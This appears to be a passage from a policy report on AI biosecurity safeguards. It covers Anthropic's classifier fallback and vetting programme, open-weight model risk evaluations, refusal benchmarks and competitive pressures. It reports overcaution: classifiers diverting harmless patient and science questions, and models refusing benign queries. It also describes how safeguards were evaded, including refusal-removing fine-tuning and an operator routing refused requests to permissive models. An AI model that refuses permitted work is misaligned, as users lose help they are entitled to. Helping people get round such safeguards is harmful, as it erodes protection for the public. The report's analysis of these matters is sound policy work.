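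A wrong approval could also have worse consequences over time, because in September OpenAI promised eligible organisations access to new Rosalind models as it releases them. A laboratory that passed the checks for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could later receive a model that is much better at protein design or virology. OpenAI reserves the right to ask existing customers for more information, but it has not promised to vet them again for each new model.

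## Anthropic's Claude Fable 5: broad biology restrictions, then a partial loosening

OpenAI built a separate biology model and vetted the customers for it. Anthropic instead released one general-purpose model under two names. From June 2026 the public could use it as Claude Fable 5, which passed nearly all biology questions to an older model. Selected organisations could use it as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Two months later Anthropic let Fable 5 answer everyday biology questions but kept its restrictions on professional research questions.

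### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic first tightened its biology safeguards in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections defined in its policy. The policy required them once a model could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it wanted the protections in place before it needed them and expected to improve them with practice.

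Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but the company could not rule the risk out. He added that Anthropic could return to its weaker standard if further tests showed the model did not need the stronger one.

The classifiers of that period blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic exempted some users after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed company policy and kept their systems secure. It also offered rewards to outsiders who reported ways to bypass the classifiers.

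Anthropic's 2026 policy, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, an improved Mythos 5, using expert testers, automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still fell short of the policy's "next risk tier", presumably CB-2. Later that month Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

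The company has nevertheless said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". A model can therefore seriously concern Anthropic without crossing CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic itself judges how far the model is from that threshold. It used this discretion to be stricter, restricting almost all biology in Fable 5 before any of its models had reached CB-2.

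### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 at the same price. Mythos 5, with its computer-security safeguards lifted, went to "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). No outside biologist had an equivalent version at launch, but Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join their own programme "in the coming weeks".

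Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting so much more biology than before. It had become concerned about well-resourced groups doing high-risk research, whereas its older safeguards mainly targeted novices. Its models had also become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect how the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy assembles, and they did better than specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task. Dyno Therapeutics, which also supplied data for a test of GPT-Rosalind, provided unpublished candidates for the test.

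That result gives only limited reason for concern about general-purpose models. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it falls far short of building a working virus.

The broad restriction also let Anthropic launch sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Because Anthropic didn't wait, programmers, lawyers and bankers could start using and paying for Fable 5 in June.

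### What happens to a biology question

A classifier checks requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model answers, and in June Anthropic had set it to catch most biology. If a patient had pasted in blood test results and asked why one liver enzyme was high, the classifier would probably have flagged the question, even though the answer could not help anyone build a weapon. Claude Opus 4.8 would then have answered instead, and the patient would have seen a notice about the switch.

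The patient still gets an answer, which Anthropic considers far better than a refusal. However, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the system refused some flagged prompts and passed others to a weaker model.

If a scientist asks for help redesigning a protein, the classifier flags this request too, and the older model answers as well as it can. The scientist loses the ability that makes the new model attractive. If someone asks for help with a known biological weapon, the older model should not answer either, because Anthropic has long used narrower classifiers to block such questions on its other models.

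Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved any fallback, for biology or for any other reason. This average is a poor measure of what biologists experienced. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Anthropic also began keeping all requests to its Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time an employee looked at this data and not to train models on it. Drug companies guard unpublished research closely, so for them the retention was a drawback separate from the fallback.

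### Complaints from users and testers

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the launch "was swiftly greeted with a backlash from AI researchers" over the rerouted questions. Anthropic was partly responsible for the backlash because it had promoted the model's biology capabilities while withholding most of them. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

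Several independent testing organisations said they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Others would not submit their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. The fallback made it harder for outsiders to check the restricted model's biology capabilities, so they had to rely more on Anthropic's own results.

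Anthropic first responded by releasing another model, Claude Opus 5, in July. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it dealt with many of the complaints about Fable 5. The article lists frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions, Fable 5's high price, its absence from most subscription plans and the 30-day retention rule. Opus 5 was somewhat less reliable on facts, but the article judged it a welcome alternative for most developers.

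### Why Fable 5 disappeared for three weeks

Within days of the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US Department of Commerce export control directive that barred foreign users inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains. The government first allowed trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

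ERP Today ties the ban to cybersecurity concerns, and biology does not appear to have played a part. The changes Anthropic made afterwards fit that account. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came back, some routine coding and debugging tasks also fell back to Opus 4.8. Most biology requests had done so since the first day.

The suspension still affected biologists indirectly. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations after the ban, and Anthropic's later programme for life scientists began with the same limit.

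### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic announced that its new classifier caused about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks than the June classifier.

Staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate restricted from permitted content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

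Anthropic describes the change as a narrower safety margin. The June classifier caught dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and many that were almost certainly harmless. The August version catches far fewer requests in the last group. It still catches ambiguous requests because people with bad intentions can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

| Request | At launch in June | After 7 August |
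|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or a laboratory result | Usually Opus 4.8 | Usually Fable 5 |
| A clinical question from a doctor or nurse | Usually Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 more often than before |
| Virology, toxicology or molecular design | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

The update helped patients, students and clinicians but did little for laboratory researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

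In August, Anthropic described the 85% figure as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks across its products, but in September it described it as the fall in how often the safeguards fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two measurements differ, though they could give similar results if nearly all the fallbacks had come from such questions.

### Explanations for the loosening

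Anthropic says it loosened the restriction because the first classifier flagged too many harmless requests. The changes are consistent with this explanation, and Anthropic had promised in June to narrow the safeguard. To support its account, it published the 85% figure, an outline of the retraining and a diagram. It did not publish how many requests it tested or how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. The rate of missed harmful requests matters most, because a developer can always reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive.

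Anthropic probably prioritized the correction because of customer demand. The company wrote that it had known the restriction would frustrate people, and in its September announcement it said customers had complained about safeguards, price and data retention. This explanation is consistent with Anthropic's account, since customers were complaining about the false alarms.

Competition with OpenAI is a weaker explanation for the August update. Vetted laboratories could already buy GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offered select institutions a less restricted service. The August update gave those laboratories no reason to switch because it still blocked professional research, though it may have helped Anthropic compete for people with everyday health questions. Competition could better explain Anthropic's later access programme, which offers laboratories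 an alternative to GPT-Rosalind.

Park argued more cynically in Forkast that Anthropic was presenting its safeguards as a competitive advantage before selling shares to the public. She also argued that it was no coincidence that the update appeared just as *Science* published the phage genomes designed with Evo, but she gave little evidence for the connection. The phage results had been public as a preprint for almost a year, and Anthropic said it had spent several weeks on the classifier. The company may have chosen a convenient day for the announcement, but that would not explain why it did the work. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* described the update more accurately as "a careful bet", since it lifted restrictions on the easy questions but not the hard ones.

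### The Life Sciences Verification Program

In August, two months after promising biologists access within weeks, Anthropic wrote in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its most capable model still blocked life science research and that an access programme was among its highest priorities. At the beginning of September, it announced Mythos 5.1 and the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described the programme as invite-only at that stage.

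In June, Anthropic planned to give biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. Participants instead receive a version with safeguards designed for professional research, and the model's other safeguards stay in place. This could give more protection than OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-Rosalind, which has no real-time blocking of unsafe answers. The difference depends on what the adjusted safeguards still block, and they may also obstruct vetted scientists' legitimate work.

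Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and has been working with it to admit more American and foreign organisations. Government involvement provides a check that OpenAI's in-house vetting lacks, but it also means that a foreign laboratory may have to wait for reasons unrelated to its biosafety.

By mid-November, life scientists could apply for access to a newer model, Mythos 5.2, which cost 20% less than Mythos 5 had at launch. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, models had 24 hours to design proteins that attach to a target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos-class model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off.

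That last score shows a weakness in fallback as a safeguard. Passing a question to an older or smaller model reduces the danger only if that model is much worse at the task. On this test, Opus 5.5 outscored the Mythos model that Anthropic had restricted three weeks before launching it. If Fable falls back to a model this capable, the protection has to come from that model's own classifiers. One protein design test does not show that the two models are equally dangerous, but Anthropic will need to keep checking the difference as its cheaper models improve.

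### Five research cases in the September report

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which includes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. The scientists used models that were older or less capable than Fable 5, and accessed them from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services.

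Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but its classifiers had blocked much less of the work than news headlines suggest. For example, ABC News carried an Associated Press report under the headline *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

| Subject, in general terms | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for work that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked the request |
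| Planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on how one family of viruses evades immune defences | Did not block it |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Left the work largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins | Left the work largely unimpeded |

In the first case, the scientists were using a platform that served dozens of researchers, and its operator regained access to Claude within days of the ban. The operator also arranged for other companies' more permissive models to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

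In the third case, Opus 5, which has answered Fable 5's restricted biology questions since August, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers allowed the request because the proposal was about weakening a virus, which is useful for making vaccines. Anthropic pointed out that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus.

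Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, so they allowed the venom and toxin work, as intended. The company concluded that a classifier cannot detect intent in advanced research, and that the only safe way to offer such abilities is to vet the users. The cases support that conclusion reasonably well, though it also favours a product that Anthropic had begun offering the week before. Vetting would not have settled the hardest question, because several of these scientists belonged to real institutions with credible research programmes.

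Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not claim that Claude had brought a biological attack closer.

### Whether a company should judge research

Anthropic wrote that the people involved are working scientists and that it does not claim they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, in part because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The claims met some scepticism, according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI*, a Reuters report in Business Standard.

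There are good reasons to be sceptical. Outsiders can't check whether a project was worrying without knowing who was doing it. Anthropic treats hidden identities as a warning sign, but a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, even for harmless work. The company also cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, in which thousands of researchers worked on weapons without knowing it, but the same argument could cast suspicion on almost any scientist in a state laboratory, however innocent their work appears.

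In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the materials vague in progress reports for a national programme. That request is harder to explain away, because hiding from Anthropic's location checks would not require it.

In Anthropic's favour, it cannot avoid judging requests, because answering one is also a decision. It can also see plans that governments and journals would not see until much later, and it shares some findings with the authorities. It banned the two accounts in the toxin case for using Claude from an unsupported region, which avoided a judgement on the science. But publicly describing someone's research as possible weapons work is more serious than declining to help with it. A government body could do so with better intelligence and give the scientist a way to reply. Anthropic lacks that intelligence and offers no way to reply, although keeping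 the scientists anonymous limits the harm if it is wrong.

### Anthropic's own biology business

Anthropic decides who can use its best model for biology, and it also wants to discover treatments itself. In June, its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said Anthropic would do early drug research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive. The company has bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up, for about $400 million in stock, and has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams later confirmed the laboratory to Reuters and compared Anthropic's approach to that of most biotechnology firms. A spokesperson then said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

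Anthropic is also building a customer base among scientists. On 30 June it launched Claude Science, which connects its models to more than 60 scientific databases and tools. In *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, Buntz (2026) quotes a company executive's claim that Claude can now "run the work" of life science research. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). These products can use models outside the Mythos class, so Anthropic could sell to biologists while keeping Fable 5's research abilities restricted.

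The restriction therefore cost Anthropic some sales but gave its own scientists an advantage. In June they were using Mythos 5 to design proteins for 14 drug targets, and they found strong candidates for nine, which Anthropic went on to investigate. Outside biologists were sending similar questions to Opus 4.8. By September, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets attached to them, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical for the field. Keeping outsiders from a valuable tool can help the company that restricts it, even if the company does so entirely for safety.

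Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, sits on Anthropic's board. His experience could help Anthropic judge medical benefits and laboratory risks. But Novartis could gain from early access to Mythos, and its competitors need Anthropic's approval to use the same model. Nothing suggests Novartis has received special treatment.

Anthropic's governance addresses this conflict only in general terms. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the public good as well as shareholders' returns, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose some of the directors. No public rule appears to require Narasimhan to step aside when the board discusses access for drug companies, or to keep the staff who vet outside laboratories separate from those who run Anthropic's own drug research. The US government's part in the verification programme provides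 some outside scrutiny, but the government is concerned with security and may have little interest in whether Anthropic treats a competing drug developer fairly.

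## General-purpose models published with open weights

OpenAI and Anthropic vet scientists who want their least restricted biology models. Vetting protects the public only if rejected applicants cannot get similar help elsewhere, and several other developers publish general-purpose models that anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. That is also true of Evo 2, but a general-purpose model answers questions in plain language, so it can help people who would not know how to use a genome model.

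### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Less than three weeks earlier it had launched ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could neither add safeguards nor revoke anyone's access after the release.

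Developers had usually assessed open models by counting how often they refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that users can change. OpenAI asked whether a skilled attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities already available in open models.

To answer the first question, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as the attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They made a version of the model that no longer refused requests and trained it further in biology. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Most of their tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous work, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures.

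OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss-120b with o3, an earlier closed model it had rated below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training.

For the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but usually by a small margin. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

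OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. This supports OpenAI's conclusion about its own model. It also means that attackers could do more with the open models already available than those models' scores indicated.

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see the model's scores but not what scores would have led OpenAI to keep the weights private.

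The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise, or what would happen if a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and published the result. A start-up might do that for legitimate reasons, and an attacker could then begin from a model that was already better at biology.

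### How far open models lag behind

According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In 2026, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* put the capability lag at around four months. If the same lag applied to biology, a company that restricted its best model would keep that level of ability from attackers for about four months.

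There is less evidence on biology itself. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on computer-security and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to one released five months earlier. AISI tested only computer-security tasks, so its figures don't measure how far open models lag in biology.

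Steph Guerra said in an interview with RAND that her team had found the capabilities of several open models "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Her result is in the same direction as SaferAI's, but she did not name the models or give their scores, so it cannot be used to confirm the size of the gap.

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025 and releases them only with extra safeguards. An open model a few months behind GPT-5.5 would probably match some of them, so a level of ability that OpenAI considers risky enough to guard may already be free to download. OpenAI first applied the High rating as a precaution, so matching those models does not prove that an open model could help a novice build a weapon.

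### How often open models refuse

SecureBio has compared how often models refuse dangerous biology questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Of these, 249 seek information that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the researchers think models should refuse to answer them for anyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research that vetted scientists may need but the general public does not. The remaining 144 are harmless, although some are close to dangerous subjects.

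The researchers asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. Three other language models judged whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. Answers that did counted as failures to refuse, even if they included warnings.

| Model | Weights | Share of the 398 risky questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Closed | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind), July test | Closed | 73.5% |
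| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), July test | Closed | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | Open | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Open | Below 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Below 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Open | Below 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

No open model refused nearly as many of the risky questions as the most cautious closed models did. But keeping a model closed does not guarantee a high refusal rate. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12%.

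A company that hosts its model can change the safeguards after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky questions in its first test and 73.5% in July, while still answering nearly all the harmless ones. Google could not have made that change to copies on other people's computers. Changes after release can also weaken protection. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points between its two tests.

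Some of the stricter models also refused harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, whereas most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused were mainly those close to dangerous subjects, which are the ones a virologist or biosecurity researcher is most likely to ask.

Marshall and colleagues also examined "model shopping", in which someone takes a question to whichever model will answer it. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions at least some of the time. Using six models raised the total to only 388, so an attacker would gain little from trying the others.

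The benchmark does not measure whether the answers were correct or useful. An attacker might get more from a capable model that refuses half the time than from a weaker one that answers almost everything. The scores also apply only to each model as its developer released it. For an open model, a high refusal rate may discourage a casual user but offers little protection against someone willing to alter the weights.

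### What open-weight developers test and disclose

Few developers of open models evaluate them the way OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., RAND, 2026) proposes ways to test for the particular risks of open weights and reviews 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's standards, and most met none. Developers may have run tests they never disclosed, but outsiders cannot rely on those.

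Meta has its own safety framework but, according to Özcan and colleagues, published no assessment against it when releasing its most advanced open models in 2025. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. BioTIER's comparison included only one Meta model, Llama 3.3 70B, so it is of little use for judging the company's later work. It included no models from Xiaomi, a large Chinese developer of open models.

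There is better evidence about the other leading Chinese developers, although it covers their models' behavior, not the companies' intentions. GLM-5.2 refused about a third of the risky questions in BioTIER but none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. The tests differed, so the results are compatible, but they suggest that a model's refusals on one set of questions may not carry over to other work. An analyst at CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the safeguards on Chinese models "consistently weak" and cited five US government reports, which cover security generally. The analyst was arguing for American action against Chinese AI companies.

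National rules do not fill the gap. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China's rules for generative AI dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities. The European Union's voluntary code of practice advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt safety measures before release. It stresses these early measures for open models because monitoring their use after publication is so difficult.

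### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss concerned marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond that of tools people can already obtain. If an attacker can download an equivalent model today, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives scientists of a useful tool. Google DeepMind made a similar comparison when it judged AlphaFold 3 safe to release.

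The argument is sound for any single release, but every developer can use it in turn, and the small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each new release scores four points higher than the last, which is about the lead SecureBio measured for gpt-oss over DeepSeek's model. The fourth release would score 66. If models became seriously dangerous at 65, that release would be dangerous, yet its developer could truthfully say that it had added only four points.

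Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should consider absolute risk too, because a series of small steps could take open models to High or Critical without any obvious jump. They also thought that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

OpenAI's first question was meant to set an absolute limit. Because the company has not published its criteria for High, outsiders cannot tell how firm that limit is. The limit also applies only to OpenAI, so a developer with no threshold of its own could publish the next, more capable model and cite gpt-oss as an equivalent that is already available.

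### What scientists and defenders gain from open models

Open models let an organisation run AI on its own computers without depending on another company, which Guerra counts among their main benefits. A hospital can keep patient data in-house, and a laboratory can use the same version for years. A laboratory in a country that Anthropic does not serve can use a capable model without hiding its location. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured the economic benefits of advanced open models, so estimates rely on comparisons with open-source software and open science.

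More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights. They argued that open models strengthen defence and allow more people to find and fix flaws, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic did not sign the appeal. CBS News gives an example from Hugging Face's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead.

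Vaccine researchers could face the same problem, but defence is slower in biology than in computing. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine must go through trials and manufacturing. Giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time may therefore help attackers more in biology than in computer security.

The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly because of a small chance of a pandemic. It nevertheless argues that the benefits probably outweigh this harm, because outside researchers could use the models to study how to prevent a later and larger disaster in which humans lose control of AI. The essay does not advocate such releases, and calls releasing such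 a model a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial body made the decision.

These numbers are very uncertain. The author expects such models to raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. If each pandemic killed 30 million people, an increase of exactly 0.1 points would cause an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the higher total requires a larger increase or deadlier pandemics. The benefit is even harder to estimate. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could provide much of the benefit by publishing small models and keeping the most capable ones closed.

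### Proposals for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers decide how open to make each model based on its assessed risk and the evidence that safeguards work. A developer would publish a model's weights only if it had credible evidence that it could reduce the risks sufficiently, and would restrict access to more dangerous models. This would replace the choice between opening everything and opening nothing, but developers would need a shared standard, because otherwise one company could publish what a competitor had restricted.

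In BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove the most dangerous material from training data, give verified scientists access to the dual-use material, and let everyone use the rest. The developer of an open model cannot restrict the dual-use material to verified scientists, so it would have to leave that material out too. It could still offer vetted users a fuller version on its own computers.

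How well data exclusion works in a language model seems to depend on how it is done. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that this had little effect on the model's biology scores. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports better results from models trained without text on dual-use biology. These models scored poorly on proxy questions about biological threats, kept their general abilities, and resisted substantial further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. More thorough removal may explain the difference, but the two studies used different models and tests.

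Filtering may be most useful for making misuse harder. The 2025 essay includes a guess that it could reduce the risk from open models by a factor of two or three, and calls for developers who publish capable models to campaign for better DNA screening as well. Guerra would prefer safeguards that nobody could remove, but she is not sure researchers will ever achieve them.

### AI agents and restricted biology tools

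An open general-purpose model could also weaken the restrictions on specialised biology models. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that AI agents may increasingly be able to imitate parts of a restricted tool by using published papers, documentation and open-source software. They might also help someone restore an ability that a developer had deliberately left out of a model, or find another tool that does the same job. Several groups of experts rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its published method. If agents made such work quicker and easier, withholding a model's weights would offer protection for less time.

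The Forum presents this mainly as a risk to prepare for. The available tests cover choosing and starting a program, which is much easier than recreating one that its developer has kept secret. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. The paper called for further tests of whether agents can design things with those tools.

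The Forum says developers should test whether agents can rebuild restricted tools, and should check agents together with biology tools instead of separately. It also suggests additional authorisation, records of use and human review for risky work. It doubts that safeguards inside individual biology tools will be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them.

Most of these controls require a company to host the agent. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, no company can review the work or notice a suspicious pattern. The Forum says open models may also be more worrying because people could modify them, or combine them with other tools, to get around safeguards. It also supports DNA screening and controls on hazardous data, which can work whichever model a person uses.

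RAND (2026) likewise recommends several layers of defence. Guerra and her colleagues set out nine measures, including safeguards for open models, managed access, wider screening of materials and customers, and faster responses to outbreaks. They found that several of these would lose effectiveness if the United States acted alone, and many of the leading open models come from China. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Some of the nine measures will take years to build, so her team wants work on them to begin before AI crosses those thresholds.

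## What the cases show about commercial competition

A company that restricts its biology model may lose customers to a rival that does not. If the rival's model is just as capable, the public gains little protection and the careful company loses money. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that many safety researchers see their employers as trapped in this way. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports his view that a company can either stop and let less conscientious rivals take its place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

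If this argument is right, competition should weaken safeguards over time. The biology cases only partly support it, because commercial interest sometimes favoured restriction.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies sell equally good models to biologists, and each must decide whether to restrict its own. Without restrictions or accidents, each would make a profit of 100 a year. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

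Restricting a model costs 5, which pays for classifiers and staff who vet customers. If only one company restricts its model, it loses 20 in profit to the other. Each unrestricted model causes expected damage of 100 a year. Each of the two companies bears 10 of that, for example through lost public trust, and everyone else bears 80.

| | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restricts** | Both earn 95 | Company earns 65, rival earns 110 |
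| **Company does not restrict** | Company earns 110, rival earns 65 | Both earn 80 |

Whatever its rival does, a company earns 15 more by leaving its model unrestricted, because it saves 5 in costs and gains 20 in sales but bears 10 more in damage. Both companies therefore leave their models unrestricted and earn 80, although they would have earned 95 if both had restricted them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public bears damage of 160 that appears in neither company's accounts.

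Lost sales matter more here than the cost of the safeguards. If no customers switched to a competitor, each company would earn more by restricting, even if its rival did not.

Safeguards seem to cost fairly little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that classifiers against biological weapons made up close to 5% of the cost of inference (the computing that answers customers' requests) in some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Even if all that spending had been on inference and every model had needed the full 5%, the classifiers would have cost about $450 million, less than 3% of revenue.

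Lost sales could be much larger. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers evidently move to new models quickly. The figure does not show how many would have left for a competitor if Anthropic had had nothing new to sell, but they had alternatives such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot was selling at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

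### Changes that reverse the result

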